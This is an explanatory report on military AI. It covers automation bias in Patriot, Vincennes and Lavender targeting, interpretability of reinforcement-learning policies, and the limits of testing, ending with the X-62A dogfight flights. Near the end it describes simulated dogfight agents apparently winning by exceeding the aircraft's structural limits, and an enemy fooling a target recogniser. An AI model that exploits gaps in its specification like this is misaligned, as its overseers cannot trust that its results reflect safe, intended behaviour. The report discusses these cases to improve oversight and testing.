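During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriots had misidentified both jets as enemy missiles, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that the two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot engagements in that phase of the war.

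None of the accounts lists machine learning as a cause. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of failures in the automated tracking, the system for telling friend from foe, and an organisation that favoured the automated settings. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the batteries had deployed expecting heavy missile attacks, which would leave little time for human decisions. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) add that false targets could appear on the crews' displays, and that their simulators had not prepared them for this. The crews therefore had little practice in doubting their displays.

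Army researchers recommended giving operators more effective control and reconsidering how much expertise they needed, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Telling crews to trust their equipment less would not have been enough. Aboard the *Vincennes*, the combat system had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian but the crew rejected this, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

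### Do people trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies; its opposite is algorithm aversion. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that automation bias and short decision times systematically turn human supervision into rubber-stamping, but the experimental evidence is more mixed.

In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged from pictures whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser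 had completed "extensive testing and training" and whether the advice was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

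However, some people changed to the right answer, so changing an answer is not always automation bias. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who listens to AI than about who trusts it too much.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where people could verify the answer from the picture, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following the AI when it was wrong, against 18% for the civilians. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was human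 made little difference. Military training may explain these results, but the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This may well overstate their distrust. The number of trials is about what we would expect if they counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant. People who kept a correct answer would then count as rejecting the advice.

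In an Australian experiment, 81 officer cadets watched clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and decided whether to shoot. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that adding AI-style labels to the clips made no detectable difference, whether the labels were right or wrong (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). A sample this small could miss a modest effect. The longer report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people are confident about what they see.

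*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was weaker in studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs than in studies of online workers doing tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Automation bias therefore seems most likely when people cannot easily check an answer and have little reason to try.

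### Lavender and the twenty-second review

A list of suspected fighters drawn from surveillance data is hard to check by eye. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. GRIP's *Algorithmic targeting* (2025) puts the number at 37,000 in the first weeks of the war.

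Officers did not have to examine thoroughly why the system had chosen someone, according to the passages in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). One source said staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male.

Reviewing 37,000 people for twenty seconds each would take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, which 50 reviewers could finish in roughly three weeks. If the reports are right, the short reviews were partly a choice, although qualified reviewers may have been scarce. What the reviewers checked matters even more than how long they took, because confirming that a target is male cannot reveal that he is the wrong man. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) cites +972's report of a 10% error rate, which would mean about 3,700 errors if it applied to the whole list.

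GRIP states that Lavender relies on machine learning. Lavender reportedly uses labelled examples, which would make it at least partly supervised. None of these accounts describes reinforcement learning.

According to the Inquirer, the Israeli military confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said the output is only advisory and humans make the key targeting decisions. An article in *JUSTICE* likewise says only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. Both statements are consistent with the reported review times, since a person can make a final decision in 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the early claim that people had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They attribute the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If so, the main question is why commanders chose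 those levels, not whether individual reviewers trusted the machine too much.

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested how Israeli military personnel respond to such systems. They built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 people, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if it would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

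The finding weakens the common assumption that soldiers naturally defer to AI, but it does not refute the reports about Lavender. People who hesitate over one strike in an experiment may still approve a long list of strikes in wartime when their commanders have told them they can.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Information that makes people accept AI recommendations more often helps only when the recommendations are right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 people, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted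 words.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer scored 88%. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious.

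In targeting, even a gain in overall accuracy could hide a serious problem. Suppose a system recommends 100 attacks, of which 90 are right, and the operator's approvals change as follows when the system adds explanations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations approved (of 90) | 72 | 81 |
| Wrong recommendations approved (of 10) | 4 | 6 |
| Correct decisions in total | 78 | 85 |

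The operator makes seven more correct decisions but approves half as many again of the wrongful attacks.

Explanations did help in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). Factory workers inspected electronic products for defects, and radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Some saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of a picture that most influenced the AI. Factory workers who saw heatmaps had a median error rate one-fifth that of workers who used a black-box AI. A heatmap shows an expert where to look, and the expert can then check that spot for a defect or lesion.

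*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a reason for the mixed results. People used explanations when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to understand, and this reduced overreliance. Paying them more for good work also reduced it. People seem to overrely on AI partly because they decide that checking is not worth the effort.

A useful explanation makes checking easier. A highlight over a gun barrel might cut a drone operator's check from eight seconds to two, if the highlighting method correctly shows what the network used. A note that a suspect's phone "often changes location" doesn't give the reviewer anything similar to look at.

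### Confidence scores, practice and records

Bansal and colleagues found that a confidence score helped people about as much as a score with an explanation. But a score has to be calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 answers with 80% confidence are right. Their neural network's scores were not calibrated, so the researchers had to correct them using data from the same task. Such a correction may fail in new conditions, so a display should also warn operators when the system is working in conditions nobody has tested it in, such as snow.

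The researchers also tried explaining the two most likely answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. A drone operator who doubts the system's answer would also need something else to consult, such as a second sensor, to find the right one.

Training can help operators recognise errors. Instructors could plant 20 known mistakes in an exercise, including some that testers have found in the real system. An operator who stops only 12 is letting about 40% through. Such practice may matter more as systems improve, because an operator whose system errs once in 1,000 cases may not see a mistake until one kills someone. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

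CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* reports that interfaces can mislead even highly trained users such as pilots, and recommends keeping designs consistent, particularly during system upgrades. If operators have learned that a red box means "enemy", an update should not change its meaning to "unidentified".

Finally, the system can record what the operator saw, how long the check took, what other evidence they opened and what they decided. Commanders can learn little from a high approval rate alone, because the recommendations may be good. But if operators approved thousands of recommendations after 20 seconds each, without opening other evidence, commanders would know that they need more reviewers or fewer recommendations.

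### Would the system be safer without the person?

Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that last-moment human overrides are the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors, because people have too little time and information. Some evidence supports this. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions and found that the AI would have done even better on its own. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%. Delay can also be deadly, for instance when a missile is three seconds from a ship.

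But the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. A weapon may lose that advantage in new conditions or against an enemy who has found a weakness. Accuracy scores like these also count all errors equally, whereas a commander may reasonably accept several missed tanks to avoid hitting one bus. And a person may have information that the system lacks, such as a radio message about a ceasefire.

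There is therefore a strong case for keeping a person in the loop when that person has time to check the decision and evidence of their own. If they have neither, their approval adds delay and makes them formally responsible for a decision they could not properly make. Automatic overrides can cover some dangers in the last few seconds. People can also choose the permitted targets and the area of attack in advance, as Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes. This might give a commander hours instead of seconds to decide, but the commander then has to predict what the system will do in that area without further help.

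## What can interpretability methods show about a learned policy?

Interpretability methods can show which inputs a policy responds to and approximate the policy with rules that people can read. Researchers have also found what appear to be plans inside a few small networks, and have changed the networks' behaviour by altering those plans. The most detailed results come from puzzles and board games, which are much simpler than air combat.

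A useful explanation of a policy is faithful, meaning that it matches what the policy computes, and helps people predict the policy's next action better than they could without it.

Suppose an interceptor drone sometimes breaks off a pursuit and flies home, and its engineers say it does this when its fuel runs low. Their explanation may fit every recorded flight even if the network actually responds to distance from base, because the drone was low on fuel only when it had flown far from base. In that case the explanation is unfaithful, and it would fail the first time the drone ran low on fuel close to home. A printout of all the network's weights is completely faithful, but nobody could predict the drone's behavior by reading it.

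Researchers seldom test whether explanations help users. Of the 238 works on explainable RL that Saulières counted, only 55 included a user study. Most methods explain either a whole policy or a single action. Only 13 works explain a sequence of actions, although accident investigators often need that kind of explanation.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of a picture that most influence a policy's output. One common method blurs one small patch of the picture at a time, reruns the network and records how much the output changes. If blurring a truck cuts the probability of "turn left" from 0.8 to 0.3, and blurring a tree cuts it only to 0.79, the map will highlight the truck but not the tree.

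The map shows that the truck matters but not why. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about RL agents that rested on saliency maps. Researchers used the map to propose an explanation of the agent's behaviour in 40 of these claims, but backed up only 3 of the 46 with further experiments.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations. One came from the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Saliency maps often highlight a gap, or "tunnel", in the wall, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should move with the tunnel. But the highlight faded when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they shifted them to the right. It also failed to reappear properly in a mirror image of the whole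 scene. The agent was responding to something about that part of the screen, but the map could not show what it was.

In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the saliency maps highlighted the score display about as strongly as the agent's own character. The researchers tampered with the displayed score in four ways, such as fixing it at one number or resetting it every few steps. The agent did worse, by amounts that depended on the type of tampering, but the maps hardly changed. The maps correctly showed that the score was important, but not which changes to it would harm the agent's performance.

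The last explanation was that the agent avoided enemies by noticing the ones nearby, since close enemies seemed more salient. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency, so the pattern was mainly the observer's impression.

Blurring also creates pictures unlike any in training, so the network's response to them may be poor evidence of its normal behaviour. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, which researchers must then test, and this seems right. If a map highlights the time stamp on a drone's pictures, researchers have a good reason to remove the time stamp and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

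### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Another approach is to train a simple, readable model to imitate the network. Suppose the interceptor's network chooses between holding its course, turning after the target and going home. Its inputs include the remaining fuel and how fast the bearing to the target is drifting. If the bearing stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two aircraft are on course to meet, so a good policy holds its course when the drift is small. The engineers have records of six situations:

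| Situation | Fuel | Drift (degrees per second) | Network's action | Value lost by the worst action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.2 | Hold course | 1 |
| B | 70% | 0.5 | Hold course | 1 |
| C | 60% | 3.0 | Turn | 6 |
| D | 35% | 2.5 | Turn | 5 |
| E | 25% | 0.3 | Go home | 9 |
| F | 20% | 2.8 | Go home | 9 |

A decision tree that asks only one question can get at most four of these right. "Is the fuel below 30%?" and "Is the drift above 1.5?" both manage four, so counting mistakes does not help to choose between them. The last column does. A tree that goes home when fuel is low and otherwise turns is wrong only about A and B, at a cost of 2. With the drift question, the cheapest set of mistakes costs 11. The program therefore asks about fuel first and adds the drift question for the remaining cases:

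1. If the fuel is below 30%, go home.
2. Otherwise, if the drift is above 1.5 degrees per second, turn.
3. Otherwise, hold course.

This tree matches the network in all six situations, and a pilot could memorise it. But its 30% fuel threshold is halfway between 25% and 35%, the nearest recorded fuel levels, and the network might switch anywhere between them.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses this kind of weighting in a method called VIPER. A tree trained only on the network's own games would soon play badly, because its small mistakes lead to situations that never arise in those games. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches, adds these records to the data and builds a new tree. The researchers repeated this 80 times for the video game Pong.

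| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Making a simulated "half-cheetah" run | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Nodes include both the questions and the final actions. The weighting helped a great deal. Without it, a perfect Pong tree needed 7,967 nodes.

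A tree can play as well as the network and still explain it poorly. In simplified Pong, both had perfect scores over 50 games. A proof tool then showed that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not have this fault. Bastani and colleagues wanted to use the tree in place of the network, so they could repair the tree and ignore how it differed from the network. But if the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, every disagreement between the two is an error in the explanation.

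Engineers can measure how often the two disagree by comparing them in new situations. Even perfect agreement would not show whether the interceptor's network uses fuel or distance if fuel and distance are correlated in the data.

### Named rewards and "what if" questions

To explain why a policy prefers one action to another, engineers can split the reward into named parts and train a separate value estimate for each. The supply vehicle that chose between a valley road and a ridge track earned points for deliveries and lost a point for fuel. Its values split like this:

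| | Deliveries | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley road | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Ridge track | 8.1 | −1 | 7.1 |
| Advantage of the valley | −0.9 | +1 | +0.1 |

The vehicle reduced its chance of delivery to save one point of fuel. An officer who sees this may well decide that the reward is wrong.

Saulières found that eight of the ten works that explain actions through rewards use this method. One of them compared two speeds for a robot working alongside a person, showing how much each speed would raise or lower four types of reward. The method works only if the designers can divide the reward into parts that mean something to the user. It also describes the rewards expected from the policy's actions, but the policy may not select actions on that basis.

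Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have led to a different action, such as "it would have gone home if the fuel had been below 30%". For the interceptor's tree, the first rule gives this directly. For the network, engineers can take situation C and lower the fuel reading one percentage point at a time, holding the other inputs fixed. If the action switches at 27%, they have found that the network's threshold in that situation differs from the tree's 30%. If it never switches, the network was not using fuel in that situation, and they can try the distance reading next.

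This is harder when the input is a picture, because the alternative picture has to be realistic. Saulières reproduces an example from the game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the agent moved right and the researchers wanted a similar picture in which it would have moved left. One method generated a picture without Ms. Pac-Man in it. This changed the network's output, but a player learns nothing from a situation that cannot occur. A later method generated a more sensible picture, with Ms. Pac-Man in a safe spot on the left of the maze.

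### Explaining a simulated fighter jet

*Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (Kar, Dey and colleagues, 2025) applied a related idea to air combat in a simple two-dimensional game. The agent received 13 numbers, such as the distance to its target and whether an enemy was visible, and chose from six actions: carry on, turn left, turn right, accelerate, decelerate and shoot. It succeeded in 825 of 1,000 test games.

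To explain the agent's choices, Kar and colleagues compared the average reward for each action it chose with the average for the actions it could have chosen instead. When the agent fired, firing earned more on average than the alternatives would have. It rarely slowed down, which they attribute to the risk that the enemy would hit a slow aircraft.

This comparison shows that the training worked, since the agent's choices generally led to good results, but it is less useful for explaining those choices. An average over 1,000 games cannot show why the agent turned left at a particular moment, and the comparison does not show how the network determined when to shoot. Kar and colleagues also did not test whether studying these rewards helped pilots predict the agent's next move.

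### Reading concepts inside AlphaZero

The methods so far mostly treat the network as a box with inputs and outputs. Probing looks at the numbers inside. For every chess position, each layer of AlphaZero's network produces a long list of numbers, z. A probe is a simple formula,

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

whose weights researchers adjust until the result predicts some concept, such as whether a player still has a bishop. If so simple a formula works on new positions, the layer must contain the information in a form that is easy to extract. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

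Such probes find only concepts that people have already named. To find new ones, Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for a set of weights, with as few nonzero values as possible, that gave a higher result all along the preferred line than along the rejected ones.

In one puzzle based on such a concept, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked a pawn move, and then moved the bishop back to that same square. The pawn's new position made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing it.

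This study's final test is one of the few that measured whether people got better at predicting a policy, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages fit 12 puzzles per stage for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean that the four together got 13 of 52 right before studying the examples and 24 of 52 afterwards. One player improved by only one puzzle. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain could be due to practice, luck or easier puzzles in the later stage. The players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

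The players also had time to think, unlike a drone operator with three seconds to respond.

### Why changing a network beats watching it

A successful probe shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the interceptor's network has one internal number that tracks the fuel level and another that tracks the distance from base, and only the distance number affects its actions. If the two are closely correlated on the recorded flights, a probe reading the fuel number would predict very well when the drone goes home, and the recordings alone could not show which number the network uses. Engineers could find out by overwriting each number in turn. Overwriting the fuel number would change nothing, while overwriting the distance number would make the drone turn for home.

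Schut and colleagues ran a check of this kind by pushing AlphaZero's internal numbers slightly toward a known strategic concept. AlphaZero then solved more of the puzzles that required that concept. The improvement was largest for the concepts their method had captured most accurately.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban without any built-in planning. Each layer had 32 numbers for each square of the board. The researchers trained probes to predict from a square's numbers whether a box would ever leave that square and, if so, in which direction. Other probes did the same for the agent's own path.

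Together, the predictions for all the squares looked like a plan, with connected arrows leading from boxes to targets. The probes had only 160 weights each, too few to compute such a plan on their own, and similar probes given the board instead of the network's internal numbers did far worse. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, the plan became more accurate, as expected if the network was using that time to calculate.

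The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. While it played, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's numbers for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction to those at the start of the long route. For comparison, they also tried random patterns of similar strength. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

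| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe's pattern | Agent's path: random pattern | Box's path: probe's pattern | Box's path: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the internal plan affects what the agent does, because the agent carried out a different plan that the researchers had chosen in advance. If they had only damaged the network, the agent might have just stumbled or stopped.

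Interventions can mislead too. In tests on the agent's path, random patterns worked in about 30% of cases, and some sets worked far more often than others, perhaps because disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to put the agent off it. A pattern that can change behaviour may not be the one that normally controls it. The researchers also had to guess which concepts to look for. In Sokoban, they could make a good guess because the network's numbers line up with the squares of the board. The network of an air-combat agent has no such layout, and the meaningful units might be manoeuvres that have no name.

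### Does looking inside improve predictions?

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured this directly, but the predictions came from a neural network instead of people. The network had to forecast the next five actions of agents playing Sokoban, and a forecast counted as correct only if all five were right.

One of the agents was MuZero, which plans by simulating possible moves before it acts. Forecasts for MuZero were right 40% of the time when the predictor was given only the board and the current action, and 87% of the time when it was also given MuZero's plan. Two other agents had no explicit plan to read, and access to their networks' internal numbers improved the forecasts only moderately. One of these two had the same kind of network that Bush and colleagues later studied, so it probably had a plan, but in a form that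 was harder to use.

Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it. For the two agents without explicit plans, looking inside the network did not improve the predictions, probably because the square had no effect on the reward and so training did not push the networks to represent it. This is worrying for weapons, because if a drone's reward in training took no account of schools, its network may contain nothing useful for predicting how close it will fly to one.

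The most accurate way to predict these two agents was to run a copy of the agent in a learned simulation of the game and watch what it did, which required no interpretation. When the simulation was accurate, this method was more accurate than reading the plans of the agents that had them. When the researchers made the simulation worse, forecasts of actions based on it generally lost more accuracy than those based on plans. So interpretability may be most valuable when engineers cannot simulate the surroundings well, which is common in war. But the most useful internal information was a plan that the designers had built into the agent from the start. The predictor was also a black box, so an officer using it would receive a forecast without a reason.

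### Do readable policies perform worse?

If a policy is readable from the start, its explanation exactly matches what it computes. Saulières counts 54 works that train readable policies directly, in forms such as rules, equations and short programs, and 34 that copy an existing policy into a readable form.

How much performance is lost depends on how readable the policy has to be. Scores in Atari Pong run from −21 to 21. The smallest VIPER tree to reach a score of 0 had 31 nodes, 15 of them questions. A tree with 127 nodes scored 20, and reaching 21 took 769 nodes, so a designer could give up one point and get a tree a sixth of the size. The half-cheetah tree scored only 4% less than its network, but it had nearly 5,000 questions, too many for anyone to hold in mind.

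*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can always trace why a large decision tree chose an action by following one path from top to bottom, but they cannot work through the tree in their heads to predict what it will do. The trace might be enough for an investigator after an accident, but a commander needs to know before release how the system will behave.

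VIPER's results may overstate how much performance is lost by using a readable tree, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are not the best available compromise between size and performance. A readable policy can also score poorly because of how it was trained, even when a good one exists. On the pole-balancing task, an older method that trained a tree directly scored only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs, although a tree with three nodes can score 200. VIPER found that three-node tree by first training a network and then training a tree to copy it.

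Perception is the harder problem. The Pong tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle, not the picture on the screen, just as the interceptor's tree received fuel and drift. As with the trees that explain clusters, its rules are only as meaningful as the measurements they use. A real interceptor would probably need a neural network to find the target in its camera picture. If that network mistakes a passenger aircraft for the target, a tree with correct rules for following the target will steer the interceptor toward the passenger aircraft.

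Designers can still make part of a system readable. In Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight entry, for example, one policy chose between three others. If that top-level policy were a small decision tree, a pilot could learn when the aircraft will attack or break off, even though the networks that fly each manoeuvre would remain opaque.

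## How far can testing establish what a learned system will do?

Testing can show roughly how often a frozen system fails in conditions like those of the test. It is much less useful for ruling out rare failures or predicting behaviour in untested conditions. In the best-documented military case, the US X-62A fighter tests, engineers showed that learned policies could fly safely under supervision, but ran far too few flights to measure how often the policies would fail.

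### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose testers release a tank-hunting munition with a dummy warhead 300 times, and it never mistakes a truck for a tank. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which is about 4.9% when p is 1%. A munition with a failure rate of 1% or more would therefore pass this test less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. With no failures in n trials, the bound is roughly 3/n.

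| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 3 days |
| 300 | 1% | 1 month |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 8 years |

A single failure makes the task harder. Testers who see one need about 470 trials, not 300, to support a claim of "under 1%".

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that their conditions match those of use and that the system does not change. If the testers made ten passes a day for 30 days, and each day's light tended to affect all ten passes alike, the 300 passes may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials. If 290 of the trials took place over desert and ten over snow, the ten failure-free trials over snow support only the claim that the failure rate there is below 26%. The testers may have run no trials in the conditions of a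 new theatre of war.

An enemy deliberately breaks the assumptions behind testing. Suppose the munition mistakes a truck for a tank only if the truck has a certain striped cover, as 1 in 1,000 does. A test on 300 randomly chosen trucks has a 74% chance of including none with that cover. An enemy who discovers the fault can put striped covers on empty trucks and draw an attack every time.

Strictly speaking, retraining the network resets the trial count to zero, because the old trials tested a different network. Engineers can recover some evidence without new trials by running both versions on recordings of the old ones and studying the cases where their outputs differ. This works well for a recogniser but less well for a flight policy, because if the new version turns differently, the aircraft will encounter scenes that nobody recorded.

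### Why a network is harder to test than a program

In ordinary software, engineers can link each requirement to the lines of code that meet it and test those lines, but they cannot do this with a neural network. A network that learned to send a drone home when fuel runs low might do so at 27% fuel over forest and 33% over water, and a tester who tried only forest would not discover the difference.

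Comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Its reasons include the components' opacity and their sensitivity to small changes in input. Developers also change these systems so often that testers struggle to generalise from any one test. The Department treats AI built from hand-written rules as "just software" that poses no new testing problems.

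The number of possible situations is one obstacle. Ten conditions, such as wind, light and distance, with five settings each, make 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations. At one second per simulated trial, a computer would need 113 days to try them all. Testers of ordinary software often cover only every pair of settings, which takes a few dozen trials, because most bugs depend on one or two settings. They have less reason to expect a network's failures to depend on so few settings, because the network may combine all its inputs in every decision.

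Small changes in the input are another. Suppose a very simple recogniser multiplies each of 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. It adds up the results and reports a tank if the total is above zero. If someone brightens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens all the others by the same amount, the total rises by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

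Few people would notice the change, but it makes the network label any picture with a total between −1 and 0 a "tank". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.01. Testers could therefore add random noise to thousands of pictures without finding the weakness, but a deliberate search would find it at once. Larger networks are more complex but can have the same problem.

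### Simulation and the search for failures

Simulation makes it practical to run huge numbers of trials. A million simulated flights without a failure support a failure rate below 3 in a million, but only in the simulator. Suppose the simulator doesn't model low sun. If the real munition meets low sun on 2% of flights and fails on half of those, its real failure rate is at least 1%, and running more simulated flights won't reveal the problem.

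A few live flights can help check the simulator, even though they cannot measure how often a rare failure occurs. Testers can use the simulator to predict how tightly an aircraft will turn, or how far away its sensor will detect a target, and compare each prediction with what happens in flight. Ten clear disagreements in 30 flights would show that the simulator needs work. Engineers can also vary the simulated wind, drag and sensor delay at random during training, so that the policy does not depend on one set of values. This is called domain randomisation, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes an automatic form of it.

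Most simulated flights are uneventful, so testers also use programs that search for failures. One method, adaptive stress testing, dates from the 2010s, when researchers used it on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Suppose a drone has to keep clear of a friendly helicopter during a flight of ten steps. At each step, there is a 90% chance of calm air, a 5% chance of a gust from the left and a 5% chance of a gust from the right. The test works like this:

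1. A search program chooses calm air or a gust at each step, and the simulator calculates how the drone's frozen policy responds.
2. The program's score is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities of its choices. Calm air costs about 0.1 points and a gust costs 3.
3. If the drone misses the helicopter, the program loses more points, and the penalty grows with the distance between them.
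4. Reinforcement learning makes the choices that led to higher scores more likely, and the program tries again.
5. Engineers replay any collisions and look for the cause.

The distance penalty guides the search towards near misses before it has found a collision, and the logarithms steer it towards plausible causes. A particular collision that takes three gusts scores −9.7. One that takes five gusts scores −15.5, so the five-gust collision is about 320 times less likely. Even the three-gust sequence has only about a 1 in 17,000 chance of occurring, so an engineer running random flights could easily miss it.

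The search program may be as opaque as the policy it tests, but this matters little because anyone can replay a collision without knowing how the program found it. Engineers cannot estimate the failure rate by counting the collisions, since the program was built to produce them. A search that finds nothing may have missed a fault or used a simulator that leaves out the relevant danger. The probabilities also don't predict what an enemy will do, since an enemy will choose an unlikely trick if it works. Testers concerned about enemies should remove the log-probabilities from the search and look for any failure an enemy could cause, much as researchers did when they trained programs to beat KataGo.

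### The X-62A flights

DARPA used the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16, for its AI dogfights. The agents learned by flying "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. They consistently beat human pilots in the simulator, which had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. This may have helped them win by letting them turn harder than a real aircraft can without damage. The team added structural limits before the live flights.

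The teams ran everything in software, then connected real hardware to a simulated world before flying, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The first flights took place over several days in December 2022. Agents from four developers flew against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, while a safety pilot sat ready to take over, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which DARPA did not specify. The programme had skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved at least a year.

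The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). In September, it flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. It began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to the U.S. Air Force. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart, and a safety pilot who waited for clear signs of a collision would have had almost no time to act.

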